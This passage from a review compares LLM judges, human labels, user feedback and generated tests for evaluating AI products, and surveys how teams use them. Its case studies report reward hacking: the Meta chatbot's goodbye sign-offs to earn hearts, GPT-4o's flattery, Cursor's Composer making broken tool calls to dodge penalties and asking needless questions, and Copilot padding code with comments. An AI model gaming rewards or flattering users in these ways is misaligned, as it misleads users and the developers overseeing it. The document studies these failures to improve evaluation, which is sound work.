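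The humans were mostly paid annotators following guidelines. They had not asked the questions, and nothing depended on the answers. The only votes from ordinary people were scores on Reddit comments. This data gave the worst results of all, and models trained on it performed worse than their untrained versions. But those voters were rating one another's comments, often for being funny or early, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of training on customers' ratings of an assistant.

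For a team with a few hundred dollars, 200 human comparisons can be very useful for calibrating an LLM judge but look like a waste as training data. At $1.30 each, they would cost $260. Labels from an expert in refunds would cost more.

### Low noise and high bias?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences have high noise and low bias, while AI preferences have low noise and high bias. This roughly matches the helpfulness results, where the more consistent AI labels produced fast early gains and then plateaued, while the noisier human labels kept helping as their number grew. His advice to start with AI feedback also fits, as does his expectation that larger operations will eventually add human data. He also notes that early studies that fully replaced human feedback with AI feedback mostly tested chat, and that later work sends the difficult cases to people.

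The low noise of LLM judges is the easier half of the claim to confirm. When Qwen3-32B voted 32 times on a pair of helpfulness replies, on average 92% of its votes agreed, while two people agreed on 80% of comparisons. The comparison is a little unfair, because one person asked the same question 32 times would also be fairly consistent.

Some evidence of high bias comes from outside chatbots. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from the question sites Zhihu and Quora and from Reddit, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. They then asked DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama models to write answers for each level. To make an answer more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. The answers that people had voted for stood out more for emotion and memorable wording, and contained slightly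 less explicit reasoning than the unpopular ones. A rule for predicting popularity that was learned from the models' answers did no better than guessing on the real ones. This was true for all four model families, and their errors ran in the same direction, which makes them bias.

Votes don't measure quality, and a refund customer probably does want the explanation. But the mismatch may also account for part of Reddit's poor showing in the budget experiment, because a model trained on Reddit users' preferences was graded by a judge with different preferences. Each source of training data tends to look better when the grading comes from the same kind of source. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) tested reward models against human ratings, and those trained only on synthetic data generally did worse than those trained on human data.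 One reason the paper gives is that the human training data resembled the human test data.

The claim that human labels have low bias is less secure. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked people and language models to estimate what share of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic. At least 50 members of the group had rated each of the 120 comments for themselves, and the study treated their average as the correct answer. A single estimate from a GPT model had lower variance than a single person's, as the rule predicts, but also lower bias. People consistently underestimated how many would find a comment toxic. One model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' own ratings.

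Nor does collecting more human labels always remove the noise. For the average of *k* people's estimates, Amin and colleagues write the expected squared error as

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / *k*,

where V is the variance of one person's estimate and γ is the correlation between people's errors. Only the last term shrinks as *k* grows. Suppose people have no bias, typically miss by 20 points, and have errors correlated at 0.25. Ten of them together would typically miss by 11 points, and a million would still miss by 10. A model that is always 8 points too high, with a further random error of 3 points, would miss by about 8.5. The biased model would beat any number of unbiased people.

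When annotators say which reply they prefer instead of guessing what other people prefer, and the average preference of people like them counts as the truth, their labels are unbiased by definition. The rule's "low bias" therefore depends on whose preferences the team is trying to match. If the team wants to know what customers need, labels from paid annotators may be quite biased.

Training can also amplify slight human biases, in which case some of what looks like AI bias started with people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) counted how often stylistic features appeared in the preferred and rejected answers of 2,500 human-labelled pairs, and compared this with the preferences of models trained on such data. It warns that a preference model can turn a modest tendency in the human labels into a strong one.

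### Correcting AI labels instead of mixing them

If AI labels are biased, adding a few human labels does little to correct the bias. For example, if a judge prefers the longer reply in 70% of pairs and people prefer it in 50%, pooling 10,000 AI labels with 200 human ones gives a dataset in which the longer reply wins 69.6% of the time.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the bias and subtract it. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, applied to training. The judge labels the same 200 pairs that people labelled, and the loss, the quantity that DPO training tries to make small, becomes

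loss on the AI-labelled pairs − (loss on the human pairs with AI labels − loss on the human pairs with human labels).

In the example, the judge prefers the longer reply in 70% of the 200 pairs and people prefer it in 50%, so the correction removes the 20-point difference and training no longer rewards length. If the human-labelled replies came from a different model, the method also gives more weight to those that resemble the replies in the AI-labelled set. In experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the corrected training beat simple mixing and came close to training with clean labels throughout. In some of these tests, another model stood in for the human labellers, so they show that the correction works when the labels treated as correct are consistent. Real annotators are often inconsistent.

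Simple mixing failed in the budget experiment, but nobody has yet tried this correction there. With only 200 human labels, the estimate of the bias would be noisy, for the same reasons that small calibration sets are unreliable.

### The nearest thing to a three-way test

No published experiment appears to compare a judge, generated tests and user feedback on one system. The closest is from 2024, when Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained copies of the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, on 14 sets of preferences. These included votes by Chatbot Arena's users, labels from paid annotators, votes on websites, and verdicts from language models. The table shows some of the results out of 100. The last column is a recalculation that leaves out the safety tests:

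| Training data | Who chose the better reply | Instruction following | Safety | Average | Average without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.2 | 91.8 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 52.8 | 91.9 | 61.0 | 54.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid annotators | 45.4 | 93.1 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| HelpSteer | Paid annotators | 45.2 | 92.5 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| StackExchange | Website voters | 44.6 | 92.6 | 57.8 | 50.8 |
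| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Users | 50.8 | 67.3 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Users | 50.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 50.2 |

AI verdicts ranked first with or without the safety tests, but the ranking of user votes depended on whether those tests were included. User votes improved instruction following almost as much as the best AI data did and far more than paid annotators' labels did, but they severely reduced the model's safety. Without the safety tests, the 2023 votes beat every set of paid labels in the study. Ivison and colleagues conclude that Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic replies. Liu and colleagues noticed something similar in their logs, where users sometimes praised a model for answering a request it should have refused.

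Many of these benchmarks, including those for maths, coding and factual knowledge, have answer keys or automatic checks, so a judge's preferences can't explain the whole result. But the datasets also differed in size, in their prompts and in the models that wrote the replies. UltraFeedback had three times as many examples as the 2023 Arena votes. It also scored each reply separately for several qualities, which seems to help regardless of who does the scoring, since HelpSteer did about as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the examples. AlpacaFarm allows a closer comparison because it collected both human and GPT-4 preferences. Training on the human labels gave an average score of 56.2, and training on the GPT-4 labels, with twice as many examples, gave 56.9. Both are close to the model's 56.8 before this training.

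The training method also affected how much safety fell. It fell to 67.3 when the researchers applied DPO directly to the 2023 Arena votes, and to 79.4 when they trained a reward model on the votes and used it for reinforcement learning.

These experiments all concern preferences used as training data, so they don't test generated cases as a way to find bugs, or users' behaviour after they leave the chat. A proper comparison might give three teams the same refund assistant and the same budget, and let each team use a different one of the three signals. It would then need to compare the results on a measure that doesn't come from any of the signals, such as the share of customers who received the refund they were owed. Using an LLM judge or customer ratings to pick the winner would give an advantage to the team that had trained on that signal.

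## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies can run A/B tests on very large numbers of users. These tests can show clearly that a new version changed users' behaviour, but only the behaviour the company measured. If customers click more hearts after talking to a shop's new assistant, the shop still doesn't know whether more of them received the refunds they were owed. Accounts of product failures are weaker evidence about causes. They can show which checks a company ran and what it decided, but an update usually bundles several changes, and companies seldom publish a test that separates their effects.

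### Meta's training on heart reactions

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to mark it with a heart, which they do for about one message in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to get more hearts. They chose this signal partly because it correlated with users coming back. When the share of replies a new user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. People who like the chatbot may both heart more replies and return more often, so this doesn't show that getting more hearts brings anyone back.

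The researchers trained a small Llama 3 model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of hearted replies in the training data to 10%. The labels came from single replies in separate conversations rather than the usual pairs of replies. In a side experiment on a public dataset, training on unpaired labels lowered accuracy by only about 3%, which suggests that the lack of pairs matters little.

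Han and colleagues checked the reward model by giving the same 10,000 prompts to ten versions of the chatbot and comparing each version's average predicted score with the change in hearts it had produced in a live A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, so a team could use such a model to predict before launch whether a new version will please users more. However, none of the ten versions had been trained directly on the reward model's scores, and such training is the usual reason a good score becomes misleading. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some correct refusals.

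Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the larger Llama 3 70B. All three learned from a helpfulness score and a safety score, both based on the judgements of paid annotators, and two also learned from the predicted hearts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
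| 95% interval for the change | – | 0.7% to 18.7% | 18.7% to 37.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because Meta randomly assigned users to versions but the calculation treats every message as independent, even though some people click hearts far more than others. The smaller gain could therefore be due to chance, but the larger one almost certainly isn't. A 28% gain is about 280 extra hearts per million messages.

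Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward model's score mean little because the score has no natural zero. By the reward-model formula, a gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the untrained version's reply about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. The lower weight therefore reduced helpfulness only slightly, though safety violations rose as much as they did with the higher weight.

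The sign-offs are a case of reward hacking in a live product. Users often heart the last message of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The trained models began to close conversations with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" and asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. But the sign-offs explain little of the gain in hearts. An extra 2% of messages, each twice as likely to earn a heart, would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, because the replies didn't get longer and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

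The experiment is strong evidence that training on reactions can change what real users do, but it does not establish that the chatbot became more useful. Han and colleagues leave retention and trust to future work, and the helpfulness score suggests that the chatbot did worse by annotators' standards, as far as the score captures them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had learned from users' ratings, and had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about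 a day.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the combined model:

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, including maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No launch test tracked sycophancy |
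| Safety tests | Good enough to proceed | They mostly covered malicious users |
| A/B test on a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | The company took this as a reason to launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was slightly off | The company gave the other results more weight |

OpenAI's own three steps of specify, measure and improve help locate the failures. The offline tests failed at the first step. The company's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had turned that rule into a test that a new model had to pass. User feedback failed twice at the measuring step. The thumbs ratings probably rewarded agreement during training, and the A/B test also relied on ratings and preferences, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem. The experts did notice a problem, so the failure there was in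 the decision that followed.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds detail from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Of the several candidates in the A/B test, users most preferred the one known internally as HH and were most likely to come back each day when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. The most vocal users complained immediately after the release. One possible reason the test didn't predict these complaints is that a rating applies to a single reply, where a compliment is pleasant, while people who use a chatbot all day see the same compliment repeatedly.

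### What caused the sycophancy

OpenAI established that the model's behaviour had changed, that the checks had missed it and that the company had overruled its testers. It was less certain about the cause. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries go further and report that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

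That explanation is plausible, and it fits the simulations in which Williams and colleagues trained models to please users. But testing it would require training the same update without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models, and neither account mentions such a test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the March version OpenAI went back to was sycophantic, though OpenAI described it as more balanced. The reward added in April can't explain the March version's sycophancy, but earlier training on ratings might, since OpenAI said in its first statement that it regularly uses thumbs ratings to teach its models.

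OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often, and gives evidence about the cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words.

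The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI attributes this to engineers reusing model outputs as training examples, and it found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. On this account, a flaw in one reward passed through synthetic data into a later model. The investigation didn't include retraining a model without the suspect reward, but comparing outputs for the same task is much better evidence than two changes happening in the same month.

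### OpenAI's tests since the rollback

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as sycophancy and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised sycophancy tests, a trial phase for volunteers and more weight for hands-on testing. In August 2025, OpenAI reported in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It gave no details of either, and it still tracked whether users came back daily, weekly or monthly.

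OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the most specific results. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of prompts that could elicit flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users than with the latest GPT-4o.

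Those are large falls, and the live figures matter more because they come from ordinary conversations. But OpenAI doesn't say how common sycophancy was before, or whether the same grader supplied the reward and measured the improvement. If so, some of the fall could be reward hacking. In an October 2025 addendum, OpenAI also introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, which language models grade.

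Some users preferred the old, flattering behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, its remaining fans, about 0.1% of users, protested. Fortune (2026) put their number at roughly 100,000. A company that trained on these users' ratings would have a reason to bring the flattery back.

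A safer use of user reactions is to find conversations worth examining. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then determine whether the model did something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec. Some contained failures that are hard to spot without the user's reaction. In one, the user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the code deleted entire rows. In another, the assistant kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do.

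Sheahan stresses that OpenAI doesn't train models to improve users' mood. That is wise, since a model could improve it by flattering them. The search is also badly suited to finding sycophancy, because a flattered user is usually pleased.

OpenAI also uses old conversations to predict how a new model will behave. Researchers replay them with the candidate model and count how often each kind of misbehaviour appears. The Decoder reports that they tried this on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations, and that for GPT-5.4 they fixed their predictions before looking at any live data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for problems whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. Predictions from a set of deliberately challenging prompts were correct 54%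 of the time, which is close to chance.

This approach uses realistic messages from users and verdicts from a grader, so nobody has to rate anything. The result supports the earlier finding that artificial tests poorly predict how often something happens. But it validates the messages more than the grader, because the researchers apply the same measurement before and after release, and any fault it misses would be absent from both counts.

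### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Programmers give feedback as they work by accepting or ignoring code suggestions. Cursor, a code editor, has a Tab feature that predicts the programmer's next edit, which they accept by pressing the Tab key. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on these choices.

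In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when *p*, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when *p* is lower. The real reward is more complicated and depends partly on the suggestion's size. Because the method needs users' reactions to the current model, Cursor releases a new version, collects users' choices and is ready for the next training step within two hours.

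The resulting model, released in September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers got roughly as much help as before with fewer interruptions, which is an improvement, but a smaller one than the 28% figure might suggest. A model could achieve it mostly by withholding its weakest suggestions.

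GitHub's Copilot, a rival tool, shows the same pattern. For its edit suggestions, GitHub trained a model with a language-model grader, had its own engineers use the candidates, and then let A/B tests on real users decide what to release. It reported three releases in 2025, each compared with the version it replaced. The last column below is a recalculation that multiplies the first two changes, assuming that the acceptance rate counts acceptances per suggestion shown:

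| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4% |

By November, the acceptance rate had risen, but developers were accepting slightly fewer suggestions. They had complained of seeing too many, so they may have wanted this, but the drop wouldn't be visible from the acceptance rate alone. Between May and November, GitHub tested nearly thirty other candidates, and none was good enough to replace the May model. The grader was useful for training, but GitHub didn't rely on it for the final choice.

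GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that optimising for acceptance can favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. The company now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. With its new model, that count rose by 20% and acceptance rose by 12%. During reinforcement learning, an early version learned to pad its code with comments, which GitHub corrected by adding a penalty.

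Cursor has extended its method to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report an A/B test in which the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. They give no confidence intervals.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in its reward. The engineers had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The refund assistant could similarly learn to pass difficult cases to a human if the shop scored only the refund decisions the assistant made itself.

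Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users, because people with work to finish notice when a model cheats. This argument is stronger for code than for conversation, since a programmer soon finds out whether an edit works, whereas many of the people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it. Even with code, Cursor discovered that its model was asking too many questions by monitoring how often it edited code, not from user complaints.

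Actions therefore have two advantages over ratings. They cover nearly every suggestion, while ratings cover one message in 1,000, and the person acting has to live with the result. They still do not capture delayed consequences, such as a security flaw that stays in the code for a year. The shop could collect similar data by having the assistant draft replies for its staff and recording their edits.

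### Judges and human reviewers together

The closest published parallel to the refund assistant is a set of Meta agents that answer customers for businesses. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, draw on two and a half years of data from these agents. They consider direct user feedback too sparse, and too concentrated among a few people, to be the main measure of quality. Instead, LLM judges answer narrow yes-or-no questions about a conversation, such as whether the agent followed the business's procedure, and a fixed set of rules combines the answers. The rules separate model failures from cases where the business never supplied the necessary information, because different people have to fix them.

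In the combined process, a judge and a person label each conversation independently. If they disagree, a more skilled reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. Luo and Gao compared this with each method alone on whether the agent had completed the customer's task:

| Agent | Reviewer | Correct overall | Completed tasks it recognised | Correct when it reported completion |
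|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Judge | 75.6% | 53.8% | 66.7% |
| A | Person | 67.9% | 73.1% | 51.3% |
| A | Both | 82.1% | 76.9% | 71.4% |
| B | Judge | 75.0% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| B | Person | 75.0% | 51.4% | 56.1% |
| B | Both | 81.7% | 71.4% | 67.6% |

The combination did best on every measure for both agents, but the study reports no confidence intervals or significance tests, and Luo and Gao don't claim to have shown that it is superior. The samples may have been small, since nearly all the percentages are consistent with samples of 78 conversations for agent A and 120 for agent B. If those were the sample sizes, the combination got five more conversations right than the judge for one agent and eight more for the other, and much of that difference could be due to chance.

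The accuracy figures also make every review method look better than it was. They imply that agent A completed the task in about a third of the conversations and agent B in 29%, so a reviewer who always answered "not completed" would have been right 67% of the time for agent A and 71% for agent B. A person working alone on agent A was about one percentage point more accurate than that. The combination of person and judge also had help from an extra, more skilled reviewer. To measure the judge's contribution, Meta would have to compare this combination with two ordinary reviewers whose disagreements went to the same expert.

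Luo and Gao audited the judge using Youden's J, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance. When auditors first checked its verdicts on model failures against their own labels, J was −0.022. The judge had by then been in production for more than a year, and the metrics for its separate components had looked acceptable. During that time, a true improvement in the agents' failure rate would have barely changed the judge's raw score.

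In later audits, the judge's J was 0.22, 0.33 and finally 0.55, compared with 0.61 for human reviewers assisted by the judge. For missing business information, the judge's J rose from 0.30 to 0.69, above the assisted reviewers' 0.55. A machine may be better than a person at checking whether a fact is in a business's records. Even when the judge's J is 0.55, its raw score changes by only about half as much as the true rate.

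Nobody can say which change produced the improvement, because over the same months Meta revised its guidelines, released new judges, retrained reviewers and changed how it sampled conversations for the audit. The human reviewers also improved, and Meta moved them between jobs more than 70 times after testing them on conversations with known answers. On one product, the share of failures that reviewers caught recovered from 58% to 80% after an investigation.

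Meta also tests its agents with simulated customers before launch. Replaying real customers' old messages often fails, because a customer's "yes" makes no sense if the new agent has asked a different question. The simulator therefore rewords messages to fit the conversation, but it has to express everything the original customer wanted and add nothing. Luo and Gao don't claim that the simulator behaves like real customers.

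The judge eventually stopped improving. Over another ten weeks of auditing one agent, most scores stayed flat, and the judge lost about two-fifths of its recent gain on missing information. The human reviewers' labels then matched the auditors' in every case. Luo and Gao treat this as a breakdown in the measurement rather than perfect reviewing, and they advise against reporting any human score from that point on.

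## Surveys of teams that build AI products

Few companies audit a judge as thoroughly as Meta did, and most published accounts of deployed systems come from large firms. Surveys and interviews cover a wider range of teams and can show which signals those teams use and why, but the researchers didn't measure whether the teams' products improved.

### Human review and LLM judges

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents. They received 306 responses between July and October 2025, 86 of them about agents in production or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams, whose agents did jobs such as processing insurance claims and diagnosing software failures.

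For the deployed agents, 23 of 31 respondents (74%) used human review, 16 (52%) used LLM judges or similar checks, and 13 (42%) used fixed rules, such as grammar checks. Only these 31 people answered the question, which was in an optional second part of the survey. With a sample that small, the true share among similar teams could be anywhere from 57% to 86% for human review and from 35% to 68% for LLM judges or similar checks.

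The categories are also broad. Human review includes checks by experts, by staff who operate the agent and by end users, as well as approvals. At one company, for example, the agent suggests a repair and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. An approval can stop a bad action, but it helps the team improve the agent only if somebody records the decision. The 52% covers six methods, including asking a model the same question several times to see whether its answers agree, so the share using a judge may be lower. The paper's abstract says 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but people ticked every method they used and weren't asked which mattered most.

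LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* (2026) draws on a much larger survey, with 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. It reports that 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used LLM judges. These figures appear to cover only organisations that run evals. If so, about 38% of all respondents used a judge, since 29.5% didn't evaluate their agents at all. LangChain has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells LangSmith, a tool for running evals. Its sample probably also includes many of its own users. Custom agents, many of them built with LangChain's software, were the third most common kind of answer to a question about which agents respondents used most.

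A newer survey found similar use of judges. Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, presents 1,048 responses that the investment firm Amplify Partners collected with the software companies Notion and Vercel. Of those who answered the question on evaluation, 41% used an LLM judge and 61% used manual review or "vibe checks", in which someone tries the system and forms an impression. About two in five is therefore a reasonable estimate of judge use in mid-2026, at least among the founders and engineers who answer such surveys. About 68% of Yaron's respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people.

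A less experienced group gave very different answers. In DataTalks.Club's *AI Engineering & LLMs*, a survey by an online community for people who work with data, 38% evaluated outputs manually, 17% had automated evaluation and 31% did no systematic evaluation. These percentages could come from as few as 29 answers, and the survey didn't separate LLM judges from other automated checks.

Human review ranked first in all four surveys. It had also ranked first a year earlier in Yaron's *The 2025 AI Engineering Report*, and 70% of the app builders in Vercel's *State of AI* tested outputs by hand.

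### User feedback and generated tests

None of these surveys gives a separate figure for explicit user feedback. In Yaron's 2026 survey, 27% evaluated outputs with "online user feedback / production metrics", which could mean thumbs-down clicks or a fall in completed orders. Another 45% figure, for "human preference feedback", could refer to feedback from users or from paid annotators. In a separate question about what they monitored most closely in production, 37% included user satisfaction or feedback among up to three choices. A team that monitors its satisfaction score but doesn't use it to compare versions could reasonably choose user satisfaction here without selecting "online user feedback / production metrics" as an evaluation method.

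Pan and colleagues' interviews suggest that user feedback matters more than their survey categories show. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a prepared set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Pan and colleagues don't report how many teams used each.

The only figure for generated tests comes from the investor Tomasz Tunguz. His *ai builders survey 2025* reports that 65% of technical builders used synthetic data to generate evals and 24% used it for fine-tuning. The 65% figure is doubtful because the page gives the number of teams as 375 in one place and 413 in another, and the heading above the figure says 85%. It is also hard to reconcile with the other surveys, because only 52% of LangChain's respondents ran evals on any kind of test set, and only 27% of Yaron's used "golden" datasets or test sets. Tunguz's respondents may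 have been further along, or may have counted occasional use.

| Survey | Human review | LLM judge | User feedback | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 74% | 52%, including similar checks | Partly counted as human review | Not an option |
| LangChain | 60% | 53% | No figure | No figure |
| Yaron, 2026 | 61% | 41% | 27%, including production metrics | Not an option |
| DataTalks.Club | 38% | Part of 17% automated | No figure | No figure |
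| Tunguz | No figure | No figure | No figure | 65% |

Figures for synthetic training data are more consistent. Tunguz's figure was 24%, and Vercel found that 23% used synthetic data to train or enhance models. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, which covers the same survey as Yaron's 2026 talk, reports that 19% used it to adapt or improve a model's behaviour. The questions differed, but the share is probably about a fifth to a quarter.

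Most product teams don't train models. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, and 14 used models exactly as the provider supplied them, partly because a trained model needs costly retraining whenever the provider releases a new version. In LangChain's survey, 57% of organisations did no fine-tuning. For most of these teams, a flawed judge is therefore more likely to lead to a poor choice of prompt than to reward hacking, which training can cause.

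### Why teams combine methods

Twelve of the 31 people who answered Pan and colleagues' question used both human review and model-based checks. About 12 would have used both if people had chosen the two methods independently, because 74% of the 31 used human review and 16 used model-based checks. The overlap therefore doesn't show that people paired the methods on purpose.

The interviews are better evidence that teams deliberately pair judges with human reviewers. Every interviewed team that used a judge also used human reviewers. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and the team sent an expert the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The insurance team worked this way, as did a team whose agent helped cloud engineers.

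The random sample is meant to find mistakes that the judge makes with high confidence. Suppose the refund judge grades 1,000 replies and has low confidence in 150 of the grades. The shop's expert reads those 150 replies and finds 45 bad ones. The expert also reads 50 of the other 850, chosen at random, and finds 2 bad replies that the judge had passed with high confidence. That is 4%, which suggests about 34 bad replies among the 850 and 79 in total, or 7.9% of all replies. Without the sample, the shop would know of only 45. Pooling the 200 replies the expert read would give a failure rate of 23.5%, which is far too high because most of them were doubtful cases. But 50 is a small sample, and the number of bad replies among the 850 could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 117.

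Teams mainly combine judges and people because expert time is scarce. According to LangChain, judges provide breadth and human review provides depth. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, adds that a judge can alert a team early when it needs an expert. Pan and colleagues suggest that tasks such as customer support and compliance depend on judgement that fixed rules can't capture. Feedback can also come very late. The insurance team learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals, so it needed someone to check the work before then.

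Some teams combine methods because each reveals different failures. An article from USENIX, a computing association, describes a system for evaluating AI-generated apps that uses four kinds of signal, including whether users revert to an earlier version of their app. The article calls such behaviour the most honest signal because users lose time and progress when they revert. However, users might also revert because they changed their minds.

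These are reasons to expect a combination to work better, but the surveys didn't test whether it does. The combination did better in Meta's comparison, but chance could explain much of the difference.

### When teams don't know what to change

A team can correctly conclude from an evaluation that its product is bad and still not know how to fix it. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who worked on LLM products between February and May 2025, and 17 of them described this problem. Many worked without a dedicated evaluation team. Seventeen of the 19 collected user feedback, 15 consulted experts and 13 ran automated tests, but only three actively used LLM judges.

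The paper gives two causes. One is that the result is vague. A woman who tested one team's chatbot found it patronising, which nobody on the team had noticed. The team accepted her criticism but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the course of the conversation.

The other cause is that a precise score can still have many explanations. One participant described a failure caused by a combination of six components, which the team could identify only by developing a new set of tests. Another asked colleagues about groundedness, which measures whether the source documents support an answer. Asked what they would do if the score came out at 0.5, the best answer they gave was "monitor for trends". Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

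Van der Maden and colleagues don't rank the signals by how easy they are to act on, but the interviews suggest a pattern. Six participants doubted the value of simple ratings. One, who worked on legal research, explained that a thumbs-down doesn't reveal which of several possible mistakes occurred. People found feedback more useful when it pointed to something specific:

- One team added a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction to its rating buttons.
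- A participant who built educational software preferred a judge that quoted weak passages to one that gave a number.
- Successful teams asked experts to explain why an output had failed as well as to mark it wrong.
- A team that asked users to think aloud found that they sometimes liked behaviour its engineers considered a bug.

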